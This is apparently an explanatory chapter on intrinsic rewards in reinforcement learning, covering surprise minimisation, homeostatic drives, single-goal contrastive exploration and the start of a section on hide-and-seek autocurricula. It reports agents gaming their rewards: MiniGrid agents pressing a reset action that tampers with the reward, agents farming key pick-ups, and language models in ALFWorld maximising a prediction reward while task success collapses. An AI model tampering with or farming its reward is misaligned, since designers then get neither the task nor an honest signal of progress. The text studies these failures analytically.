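### Experiments in disruptive worlds

SMiRL is meant for "unstable" environments, where disruptive events happen whatever the agent does. To measure instability, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of a random agent's states with that of a SMiRL agent and of an agent that seeks surprise using random network distillation, then added the two differences. A negative total means that avoiding surprise changes the entropy more than seeking it does. The total was −10.4 in Tetris and −43.4 in a Doom scenario with fireball-throwing enemies, but +14.3 in the Atari game Berzerk. Most Atari games had no clearly negative total, so the researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on them.

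In Tetris, where blocks pile up unless the player clears complete rows, the SMiRL agent learned to play almost perfectly without dying. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid dying. Agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in Doom. A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it, whereas humanoids rewarded for novelty jumped off.

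These behaviours are emergent by the earlier test, since the reward has no term for rows, fireballs or falling. However, each game of Tetris begins with an empty board, so the density model learns to assign high probability to nearly empty boards, and surviving mostly requires keeping the board nearly empty. The choice of environment therefore explains much of this behaviour, just as it explains much of curious agents' success in games designed to reward skilled play with new sights.

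The agent's incentives also depend on how episodes end. For a board of filled and empty cells, the reward log p is never positive, so an agent that could end the episode by losing would have a reason to lose quickly. SelMo's humanoid had the opposite incentive, which kept it upright. Berseth and colleagues count deaths per episode, which suggests that play continued after a lost game.

SMiRL can also supplement a task reward, as it did in two tasks that already favoured stability. When a humanoid was learning to walk, adding SMiRL sped up learning considerably and reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it with a weight of 0.12 to the reward in an energy-pricing simulation, and energy use became steadier than with PPO alone.

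### The dark-room objection

The same reward favours doing nothing in environments where the scene changes only when the agent moves. An agent that stands still sees the same state at every step, so the probability of that state approaches 1 and log p approaches its maximum of zero.

Critics first raised this problem against the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that organisms act to minimise their long-run surprise. If so, an animal should find a dark room and never leave. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise, because such a life has limited appeal.

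The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the organism expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states from how surprising those states are under a particular model, which may include inborn expectations such as having enough food and water. A person with such expectations would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might not be.

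Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they optimistically expect to find something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this, because an agent that sought out the room would also be acting on an expectation about where it belongs.

The usual reply may work for the theory, but it doesn't work for SMiRL because its density model normally starts afresh in every episode. The agent therefore comes to expect whatever it has been doing, even if it has been doing nothing. A designer can supply expectations by putting chosen states into the model beforehand. When Berseth and colleagues did this with eight recordings of walking, the humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less. In Tetris, they supplied a picture of a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged blocks to resemble it. Such behaviour no longer counts as emergent, however, because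 the designer has shown the agent what to do.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

If surprise-avoiding agents sit still and surprise-seeking agents chase noise, the obvious remedy is to combine the two rewards. Simply adding them does not work when both use the same density:

α log p − (1 − α) log p = (2α − 1) log p

*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that adding a reward for raising surprise to a reward for lowering it only produces a scaled version of one of them. Its method instead trains a single network in two modes, one for each reward, and alternates between them on a fixed schedule.

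The rewards do not cancel out if they measure surprise against different experience. SMiRL rewards familiarity within an episode, while a typical exploration bonus rewards novelty across all of training. Berseth and colleagues combined the two in a maze where enemies pursue the agent and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. With SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to reach the room. With a count bonus added, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later. The bonus did not help further on the cliff or the pedestal, where the agent had already learned good strategies with SMiRL alone.

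*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) turns the two aims into a contest between two policies that take turns controlling one body. The Control policy receives log p for each observation during its turn. The Explore policy receives the negative of that total, and is therefore rewarded for leaving the body somewhere hard to make predictable. In the paper's illustration, the Control policy learns to lock a door so that the Explore policy cannot enter a room full of randomly moving objects. The paper proves that the contest leads to wide coverage of the underlying states, under assumptions about how common quiet states are. It also reports better exploration than random network distillation or SMiRL.

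S-Adapt, from Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, chooses a direction before each episode. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options pays best, decides whether the agent will earn log p or −log p. Its feedback is

f = |H − H_rand| / H_rand

where H is the entropy of the agent's states in the episode and H_rand is the entropy for a random agent. Suppose H_rand is 100. If avoiding surprise lowers entropy to 80 and seeking it raises entropy to 110, the feedback is 0.2 and 0.1, so the bandit comes to prefer avoiding surprise. The reasoning is that a random agent cannot respond to events, so a large departure from its entropy in either direction is a sign of control.

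Whether it helped to seek or avoid surprise differed between two grid worlds. In a static maze, the surprise-seeking agent found the exit, while the surprise-avoiding agent stood still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them, which removed the source of disorder, while the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. S-Adapt sought surprise in the maze and avoided it in a large butterfly field, where it caught more than half of the butterflies without any task reward.

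In a small field, however, S-Adapt settled on seeking surprise and avoided the butterflies, though even a random agent caught most of them. At intermediate densities, it switched between seeking and avoiding surprise. Choosing the direction that changes entropy most therefore does not always lead to useful behaviour. In simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, S-Adapt performed comparably to agents trained on the game score, but in Seaquest and Space Invaders, skilled and random play produced similar entropy, so it had little to learn from.

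Instead of switching, *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) uses a single target, which is information gain minus λ times the uncertainty that no amount of learning can remove. For the earlier coin of unknown bias, with λ = 0.1, the first toss is worth 0.28 − 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.21 bits. If the coin turns out to be roughly fair, the 101st toss is worth about −0.09 bits, less than an action with a certain and familiar result, so the agent explores the coin at first and later avoids it.

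The working version estimates information gain mostly from visit counts, and it was tested only on small versions of the maze and butterfly worlds. The formula also delays the dark-room problem without solving it. Once the agent knows its whole world, it has no information left to gain and only the penalty remains, so it should settle wherever outcomes are most certain.

### Needs, drives and a reward with a ceiling

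Homeostatic rewards specify what the agent should keep steady, such as its energy level. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives. A drive measures how far an internal state is from its target level, or set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Keramati and Gutkin's version, in which the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

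For example, let the drive be the squared distance from a set point of 10. A hungry agent at 6 has a drive of 16. A meal worth 3 brings it to 9 and reduces the drive to 1, for a reward of 15. The same meal at the set point would bring it to 13 and raise the drive from 0 to 9, for a reward of −9. This reward therefore penalises overeating, unlike a reward for each item eaten. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) cites Keramati and Gutkin's proof that maximising the discounted rewards is equivalent to minimising the discounted drives.

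Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave an agent three needs between 0 and 1: to explore, to grasp and to open. Here zero is the ideal, and the drive is the sum of the squares:

D(h) = h_explore² + h_grasp² + h_open²

Each need starts an episode at 0.5, so D = 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The needs grow slightly at every step until they reach 1. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up an object or changing a door's state reduces the corresponding need to 0. The reward is r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}.

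Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D_0 − D_T

The drive cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed D_0 = 0.75. Discounting does not break the limit. For three steps, the discounted sum is

D_0 − (1 − γ)D_1 − γ(1 − γ)D_2 − γ²D_3

and every term after D_0 is zero or negative. Longer episodes follow the same pattern.

The limit holds even if the agent can reset its needs to zero at any time. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, D rises to about 0.012 in the ten steps after a reset. The agent loses that much reward over those steps, and another reset only restores it.

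### A reset action in MiniGrid

Metoyer tested whether this ceiling protects the task. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to use a key to reach a ball. Quick success gives a reward of nearly 1, and Metoyer added the homeostatic reward to that. The agents learned with PPO for two million steps and saw only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. MiniGrid's "done" action normally has no effect in these tasks, but in half the comparison Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero.

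This is reward tampering because the action changes the information the reward function uses. Farming, by contrast, means repeating a rewarded event in the world, such as dropping the key and picking it up again.

The table shows how many of 20 training runs solved the task, meaning they reached a success rate of at least 90% near the end of training. Advantage normalisation is a common step in PPO. It rescales the estimates of how much better than expected each action turned out, using the other estimates in the same small batch of experience.

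| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. The KeyCorridor result was worse than the 6 successes in 20 that Metoyer had predicted.

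Agents with the reset also did worse than agents with no homeostatic reward. With normalisation on, PPO trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward with growth of 1/160 raised this to all 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. With normalisation off, agents trained on the task reward alone never solved DoorKey, so the comparison is uninformative there.

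The agents pressed the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent choosing uniformly among seven actions, so they did not learn to press it constantly. Their behaviour stayed close to random in other respects too. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Their needs still stayed low, and they collected 93% to 96% of the 0.75 reward available.

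### A bad optimum or a failing learner

An agent can neglect its task because the reward makes neglect the best policy. This was the case with the noisy television, where watching forever earned more reward than exploring, so a better learning algorithm would only find the television sooner. An agent can also neglect its task because training never reaches the best policy, even though that policy would complete the task. A different learning algorithm might then succeed with the same reward.

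Metoyer's results are of the latter kind. An episode without success earns at most 0.75. To find how much a successful episode could earn, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task and replayed it, with one reset at the start and sometimes another just before the goal. The total discounted return was at least 1.46 on every layout, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. The best of these solutions used the reset once or twice and then solved the task.

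The calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only part of it. The runs without the reset partly address this difference. With normalisation on and growth of 1/160, all 20 agents learned to reach the goal in about 20 steps from the same limited view, and they almost never chose "done". The same policies would earn about as much with the reset enabled, and their task reward alone would exceed 0.75. The network can therefore represent policies that solve the task and earn more.

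It is uncertain why PPO missed them. Metoyer suggests that a near-random agent presses the reset often enough to collect almost the whole homeostatic reward, which leaves little to gain from picking up keys and opening doors. Each press is also rewarded immediately, while success is rare, so the frequent small rewards may affect learning more than the occasional large one. The training logs are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps, but very few learned to do so reliably.

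### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a cost for every reset, in DoorKey with normalisation on and growth of 1/160.

| Cost per press | Runs solved, of 20 | Share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer calculated that, on a smaller grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, which lies between the two lower penalties. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy presses once and then solves the task, whereas the trained agents typically pressed 27 times per episode and failed. At 0.1, 27 presses would incur a total penalty of 2.7, more than three times the most an agent can get from the homeostatic reward, so random pressing is heavily penalised.

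Even with the penalty of 0.1, agents learned more slowly than they did without a reset action, and 7 of the 20 still used it at least once per episode on average. The designer also has to know which action tampers with the reward in order to penalize it.

### Farming the key

Some agents without a reset action farmed the key instead. With normalisation on, none of 20 DoorKey agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 did at 1/30. With normalisation off, no agent farmed the homeostatic reward at any rate tested.

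Farming also gave a poor return. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the farmers kept their need to grasp low, but their other two needs rose close to the maximum, and their homeostatic return was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. They too had failed to find a better policy, although in the best solution that Metoyer found at this growth rate, the agent usually dropped the key and picked it up again once on the way to the goal.

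When Metoyer instead gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up, with no ceiling on the total, all 20 agents farmed it even with normalisation off. They averaged about 297 pick-ups and an intrinsic return of 77 per episode, far more than the success reward of at most 1. The ceiling thus removed the incentive to farm, but did not always prevent farming.

### Nine failed predictions

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments. They cover 23 hypotheses, of which the results supported 14. The other nine failed:

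| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula combining growth, discounting and reward size would predict farming. | Stronger discounting should have left at most 2 farmers in 10, but there were still 7. |
| Agents paid only once per event would not farm. | The scoring rule labelled all 10 as farmers, though replays showed them prolonging episodes instead. |
| Farming sets in before agents find the goal and then traps them. | Starting agents near the goal left 10 farmers in 20, compared with 9 otherwise. |
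| Larger bonuses increase farming, and normalisation removes the effect of size. | Without normalisation, nobody farmed at any size. |
| Growing needs make agents learn faster. | Agents first solved the task after about 312,000 steps with growth and 283,000 without. |
| Normalisation increases repeated pressing of the reset. | Every agent pressed repeatedly with or without it. |
| At a cost of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail. | All 20 solved the task; the prediction was 3. |
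| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor. | Agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but none was still farming at the end. |
| Many agents partly learn the task and then lose it. | Only 7 of 77 did; the prediction was at least 20%. |

The failed prediction about growing needs weakens the case for homeostatic rewards as exploration bonuses. Metoyer attributes the fast learning to the one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, task steps that the designer wrote into the reward. When only the need to explore remained, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs if the need grew very slowly and in none if it grew at a rate of 1/160. Agents with a simple count-based bonus solved it in 17 of 20.

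The study is a single-author preprint, and its two tasks are small grids. It used one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly fixed settings. PPO adds a small bonus for acting randomly, and Metoyer did not vary this bonus, although the failed agents behaved almost randomly. Metoyer checked the returns of solving trajectories only after the experiments, on sampled layouts. Readers can confirm that the published predictions match their recorded digital fingerprints, but they have to take the author's word for when the fingerprints were made.

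### A bounded reward for correct predictions

A similar failure occurred with a different learner and much larger networks. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. At each step the model predicted features of its next observation, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in this score, so by the same cancellation it could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

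The models learned with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, the remaining differences come mostly from the small prediction rewards, and the division enlarges them. Rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 become +1 and −1, just as +0.1 and −0.1 would. Making the prediction reward smaller therefore does not help as long as it accounts for most of the differences.

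Wang reports that all eleven runs that kept this reward and left normalisation unmodified collapsed, including runs in a shopping environment. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero. Reducing the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, but removing the division by the standard deviation restored task success to the level of models trained without the prediction reward.

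This is also a single-author preprint, but its test isolates the cause better than the MiniGrid study does. In Metoyer's DoorKey experiments, agents with the reset still failed when normalisation was turned off, but PPO also failed to learn the task from the task reward alone under that setting. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the failure was due to normalisation.

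## Exploration that comes from a single goal

An agent with both a task reward and an intrinsic reward may end up collecting only one of them, as the agents with a reset action did. A designer can avoid using two rewards by showing the agent one goal state, such as a block in the correct bin, and training it to reach that state. Simulated robot arms trained this way, with no exploration bonus, have learned to push and lift objects before ever reaching the goal. They did so even though, as in the combination lock problem, the agent gets no sign of success until it first reaches the goal.

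### Learning which actions lead where

A goal-conditioned policy chooses an action from the current state and a goal state g. Its aim is to make the discounted share of time spent at the goal as large as possible:

(1 − γ) [ p(s_0 = g) + γ p(s_1 = g) + γ² p(s_2 = g) + … ]

Contrastive goal-reaching, which Eysenbach and others introduced in 2022 as "contrastive reinforcement learning", trains such a policy by repeating five steps:

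1. The agent tries to reach a goal, and the program stores the states and actions of the attempt.
2. The program draws a state s and an action a from the stored attempts, along with a state s_f from later in the same attempt. With γ = 0.99, the gap averages about 100 steps unless the attempt ends sooner.
3. It forms mismatched pairs by combining s and a with later states that belong to other examples.
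4. A network φ turns the state and action into a list of numbers, and a network ψ does the same for the later state. Training raises the dot product of the two lists for true pairs relative to mismatched ones.
5. The policy trains to choose the actions with the highest dot product φ(s, a) · ψ(g).

This dot product is called the critic. Its loss function, InfoNCE, is

L = −log [ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f)) / Σ_j exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s_j)) ]

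where the sum runs over the true later state and the mismatched ones. The fraction is the probability that the networks give to the true state when they have to pick it out from the others. With one true state and three mismatched ones, untrained networks that score all four equally give it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. If the true pair scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability is 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. A small extra penalty keeps the scores from drifting up or down together.

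If training were perfect, the critic would equal log p(s_f | s, a) − log p(s_f). A score of 1.1 would mean that s_f is about three times as likely to follow this action as to appear among later states in general. The second term is the same for every action, so the highest-scoring action is the one most likely to lead to the goal. No step uses a reward. C-TeC learns similar representations but uses them to reward the agent when the later state is a poor match for the state and action.

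### Four tasks with one goal each

Designers usually supply a range of goals from easy to hard, or let a competing agent set them. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) gave the agent only the hardest goal. The agent pursued this same distant goal in every attempt, although its policy still trained on many other states it had reached.

They had expected this to work poorly. Until the agent reaches the goal, the training data never includes the goal as a true later state, so the networks' scores for it should be meaningless. Nothing in the method explicitly encourages exploration either.

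Three of the tasks used a simulated Sawyer robot arm, and the fourth was a spiral maze. The table compares an agent acting at random with the single-goal agent, whose figures are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Random attempts, none successful | Attempts before the single-goal agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
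| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The random agent never succeeded in 600,000 attempts, so its true success rate is very probably below one in 200,000. In all five single-goal runs, the agent learned to solve each of the arm tasks.

In each of these tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. Some of its early behaviour had no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over or knocking the peg against the box. It later learned to pick up a peg it had dropped. Once the agent reached the goal reliably, it moved the object to fewer new positions.

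Grasping counts as emergent here, unlike placing the block in the bin, because the goal state shows where the block should end up but not how to get it there. Liu and colleagues identified the order of skills mostly by watching saved versions of the agent, but they also found measurable evidence of it in the box task. The representations responded more to the lid's position on the table early in training and more to its height later.

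The single-goal agent succeeded more often than a contrastive agent given easy, medium and hard goals. It also beat several versions of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control, including one with Hindsight Experience Replay and one with a dense reward that measured progress. These alternatives rarely reached the goal, except for a method that generates its own halfway goals, which had some success in the spiral.

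The failure of the dense reward is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work solved the arm tasks with dense rewards, so the result may reflect this particular set-up. They also didn't test a curiosity bonus.

In their other experiments, training the policy only on the final goal worsened performance, which suggests that practice on other states helps. Replacing the two networks with a single one that receives the state, action and goal together removed the advantage of a single goal. The separate representations therefore seemed important, but Liu and colleagues could not explain how these representations led to exploration.

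### Why the agent keeps moving on

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* that the agent heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's, and that training lowers this resemblance wherever the agent goes without finding the goal. They scale every representation to length 1 and measure resemblance as the dot product ψ(s) · ψ(g), which is 1 for identical representations, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

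They assume that the representation of a state and action equals the average representation of the states that follow, with later states discounted. The critic's score for the goal is then

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t ψ(s_t) · ψ(g) ]

Apart from the constant 1 − γ, the right-hand side is a discounted return in which each state's reward is its similarity to the goal. The policy therefore acts as if it had an exploration reward, although nobody wrote one. Bastankhah and colleagues prove the assumption for attempts that have no states in common. They also show that its two sides are proportional when the representations are spread evenly over all directions, so both sides still rank the actions in the same order.

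At the start of training, the network gives almost the same representation to every state, so every state resembles the goal. Suppose each representation has a component of 0.8 in the goal's direction and 0.6 in a direction of its own. A mismatched pair whose own directions are unrelated scores 0.8² = 0.64, while a perfectly matched pair scores 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The shared component adds 0.64 to both scores, so it doesn't help distinguish the pairs. If training removes it and puts the full length into each representation's own direction, the scores become 0 and 1, widening the gap from 0.36 to 1.

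Training on the states the agent has visited pushes their resemblance to the goal towards zero. Unvisited states still resemble the goal, so the agent goes to them next. The effect is similar to that of a visit-count bonus.

The theorem behind this argument assumes that:

- the goal's representation stays fixed, and the goal is not among the visited states
- all representations start with the same component in the goal's direction, plus independent random noise
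- the representations have many dimensions, the batches are large and the learning steps are small

Under these conditions, the resemblance of visited states very probably falls to zero. A real agent breaks the second condition because it discovers rooms one after another, but Bastankhah and colleagues found that resemblance still fell in a four-room maze. The proof also requires every representation to have length 1. The original robot-arm experiments did not impose this restriction, so the proof strictly applies to a close variant of the method they used.

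Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a true later state for every state along the successful route. These states should then come to resemble the goal, which would lead the agent back along the same path. This happens in experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### The Tower of Hanoi test

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three positions and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the puzzle has 27 possible states. Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the neural networks with a table that stored 16 numbers for each state, and gave the agent the rules for how each move changes the state.

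This agent still explored well. Before it reached the goal, the states it visited most came to resemble the goal least, and after it reached the goal, the pattern reversed. The exploration therefore does not depend on a neural network's ability to generalise.

They then replaced the lists with a table that held a separate score for every pair of states. The resulting agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and never achieved a high success rate. Both versions are lookup tables, so the comparison tests the effect of giving each state its own representation.

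The difference probably arises because, when each pair of state and goal has its own score, that score can change only when the goal appears in the training data, which requires the agent to have found it. Until then, the agent has only arbitrary starting scores to follow. When each state instead has a list of numbers, adjusting the list to distinguish the state from others also changes its dot product with the goal's list, even before the agent finds the goal. This would also help explain why a single goal gave no advantage when Liu and colleagues merged their two networks into one.

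The data an agent learns from also matters. In the four-room maze, an agent that pursued a new random goal in each attempt did not reduce resemblance to zero in the states it visited, and it often became trapped in small areas where resemblance remained slightly higher. Single-goal agents reached the goal consistently when they learned from another single-goal agent's data, but only some of the time when they learned from data collected by two classical exploration algorithms.

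### Changing what resembles the goal

If resemblance drives the agent, changing the resemblance should change where the agent goes, even if the goal and maze stay the same. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in several ways.

The researchers first placed partly trained agents close to the goal. The agents went to the nearest area that closely resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal.

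They then gave a patch of floor in one room the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often than before. Even in attempts that reached the real goal, it often detoured through the patch.

Finally, they gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's representation. The agent systematically avoided the room during and after training, and found other routes to the goal.

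The patch shows how the method can go wrong. An agent can maximise its internal reward and still waste time in the wrong place, because the representation wrongly matches that place to the goal. As with the noisy television, a better policy would only take the agent there sooner. The researchers introduced this error deliberately, but a network could learn the same error if, for example, two rooms looked alike on camera.

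The avoided room shows that designers can use the same property to control an agent. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest this could make exploration safer, but they call the experiments preliminary. The designer has to know in advance which states are dangerous, and the maze had another route to the goal.

The formula also implies that a negative resemblance discourages the agent from entering a room but does not forbid it. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps through the room, each with a resemblance of −1, and the agent can stay at the goal once it arrives. All states outside the room except the goal have a resemblance of zero. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 90.44 − 9.56 = 80.88. A detour of 21 steps is worth 80.97 and one of 22 steps is worth 80.16, so an agent that follows the formula would take the 21-step detour but would cross the room if the shortest detour took 22 steps.

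### Noise and unreachable goals

A single-goal agent should have little reason to watch a noisy television unless the noise resembles its goal. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by including in the state a number that changed at random whenever the agent was in one room of the maze. They compared the agent with one trained using PPO on a reward for reaching the goal plus a bonus from random network distillation.

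The agent with the bonus spent about two to four times as much of each attempt in the noisy room as the single-goal agent did. It visited 91% of the distinguishable states, most of which differed only in the random number, while the single-goal agent visited 36%. Without noise, the agent with the bonus visited 82% and the single-goal agent visited 90%.

The difference in task success was smaller. Without noise, the single-goal agent reached the goal in 98% of attempts and the agent with the bonus in 90%. The noise lowered these rates by about 8% and 11%. The noise was only one number in a small maze, so the result may not carry over to video games.

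The agent ignores irrelevant states, which is useful only if the goal is all that matters. In another version of the maze, the agent could also move freely in a third dimension that had nothing to do with the goal. The single-goal agent visited 40% of the states, compared with 65% for the agent with the bonus. If a later task required movement in that dimension, the agent with the bonus would probably have more relevant experience.

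The evidence conflicts on what happens when the goal is impossible to reach. In a maze experiment by Liu and colleagues, the agent appeared to head for the impossible goal, got stuck and left many states unexplored. But the table-based agent of Bastankhah and colleagues eventually covered its whole maze and then wandered at random. Its goal was a random list of numbers that matched no place in the maze, so no location stayed similar to it. A neural network may keep treating places near an unreachable goal as similar to it, which would keep the agent near the goal.

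### Teams, deeper networks and towers of cubes

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams. Each agent sees only its own observations and chooses its own actions, but all agents share a policy network and a goal. The critic learns how one agent's action relates to a state the team later reaches.

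Nimonkar and colleagues tested it on battles between small teams of units from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the goal was to defeat all the opponents. In four of the five battles, it was the only method tested that won at all. In the fifth, it won almost three times as often as the alternatives, which received a reward only for success. They do not claim that it would always beat well-engineered methods that use more detailed rewards.

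More recent work has tried to extend the method to longer tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) write that making the policy and critic networks much deeper further improves goal-reaching, but they question whether exploration and larger networks are enough for the longest tasks. Their own method, C-Slerp, adds a planner.

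C-Slerp places all representations on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. It scores how well one state leads to another as

ψ(s)ᵀ R ψ(s′)

where R is a learned rotation. Without R, the score would be the same in both directions, although knocking over a tower is much easier than building one. The planner chooses intermediate goals, called waypoints, along the arc between the current state and the final goal. If R made no change and the two representations were 90° apart, two waypoints would lie at 30° and 60°.

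The program also sets the number of waypoints. It applies the rotation repeatedly to the current state's representation and favours the number of stages that brings the result closest to the goal. The formulas need no additional planning network, but they assume that the critic is perfectly trained and that the representations are spread evenly over the sphere.

With C-Slerp, a simulated robot learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or earlier data. Random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module never succeeded in a billion steps on the eight-cube task. C-Slerp performed substantially worse with a fixed number of waypoints. These results are good evidence for adaptive planning, but not for the claim that a single goal is enough, because C-Slerp draws its training goals from a distribution and gives the policy waypoints to follow.

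Eysenbach is a co-author of all four of these studies, so most of the evidence comes from closely connected researchers.

### Is choosing the goal a form of reward design?

In one sense, a designer who chooses the goal state has clearly chosen a task reward. Liu and colleagues note that in a world with separate, countable states, the method's objective is equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. By the definitions used earlier, this reward is self-supervised but not intrinsic, like the reward for matching a photograph of a tidy table.

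The method does save the designer from having to write a reward for partial progress, arrange easier goals in order or choose the weight of an exploration bonus. The agent learns the resemblance that guides its exploration by training on its own experience.

But a single state can specify details that the designer doesn't care about. A full description of a robot with a block in a bin also includes the position of the robot's arm, and a photograph of a tidy kitchen might include the time on the clock. The agent learns to reach a state that includes these details too.

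Often the aim is to reach any state with a certain property. A basketball team, for example, wants the ball to go through the hoop, wherever the players are standing. Nimonkar and colleagues handle this with a function that extracts the relevant part of the agents' observations, so the agents have to match the goal only in that part. Someone has to choose this function, which takes much the same judgement as writing a reward.

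Preferences between outcomes also require more than one state. Bastankhah and colleagues gave each of two goals a weight, added their weighted representations and scaled the result to length 1. In their maze, the agent reached both goals about equally often and visited both in many attempts. The weights are effectively rewards. With a combined goal, the agent could also prefer a state that is neither of the original goals. If two equally weighted goals have unrelated representations, each has a resemblance of 0.71 to the combined goal, while a state whose representation lies exactly between them has a resemblance of 1.

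Some tasks have no final state. A designer may want a robot to keep a room tidy while people use it, or a program to score as many points as possible without knowing what the best score is.

A goal state also doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. In the block task, one training run produced an agent that pushed the block against a wall and flicked it into the other bin, while another produced one that lifted the block and dropped it gently. Both reached the goal, so the objective favoured the gentler method only if it was quicker or more reliable. If the block were fragile, the designer would have to add something like a penalty for hard impacts, and would then have two rewards to balance again.

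## Opponents that set each other tasks

An agent trained to reach a single goal state has little left to learn once it gets there reliably. In a competitive game, the rule for winning is also fixed, but winning gets harder whenever the opponent improves. Researchers call the resulting sequence of tasks an autocurriculum, because it arises from the competition without anyone designing or ordering the tasks. The best-known example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which agents learned to build shelters and to break into them.

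### How a fixed reward produces new tasks

A hider's expected return depends on both its own policy and the seeker's. The reward function never changes, but each time the seeker's policy changes, the hider is in effect learning in a new environment. Standing behind a box may work against a seeker that wanders at random, but not against one that has learned to walk round boxes.

Competition can also keep the difficulty at a suitable level. An agent that loses every game, like an agent at a long combination lock, has no differences in return to learn from. The same is true of an agent that wins every game. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. This is 0.25 for an agent that wins half its games, but about 0.01 for one that wins one game in a hundred. In self-play, agents train against copies of their own current or past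 policies, which tend to be about as skilled as they are.

### Six phases of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

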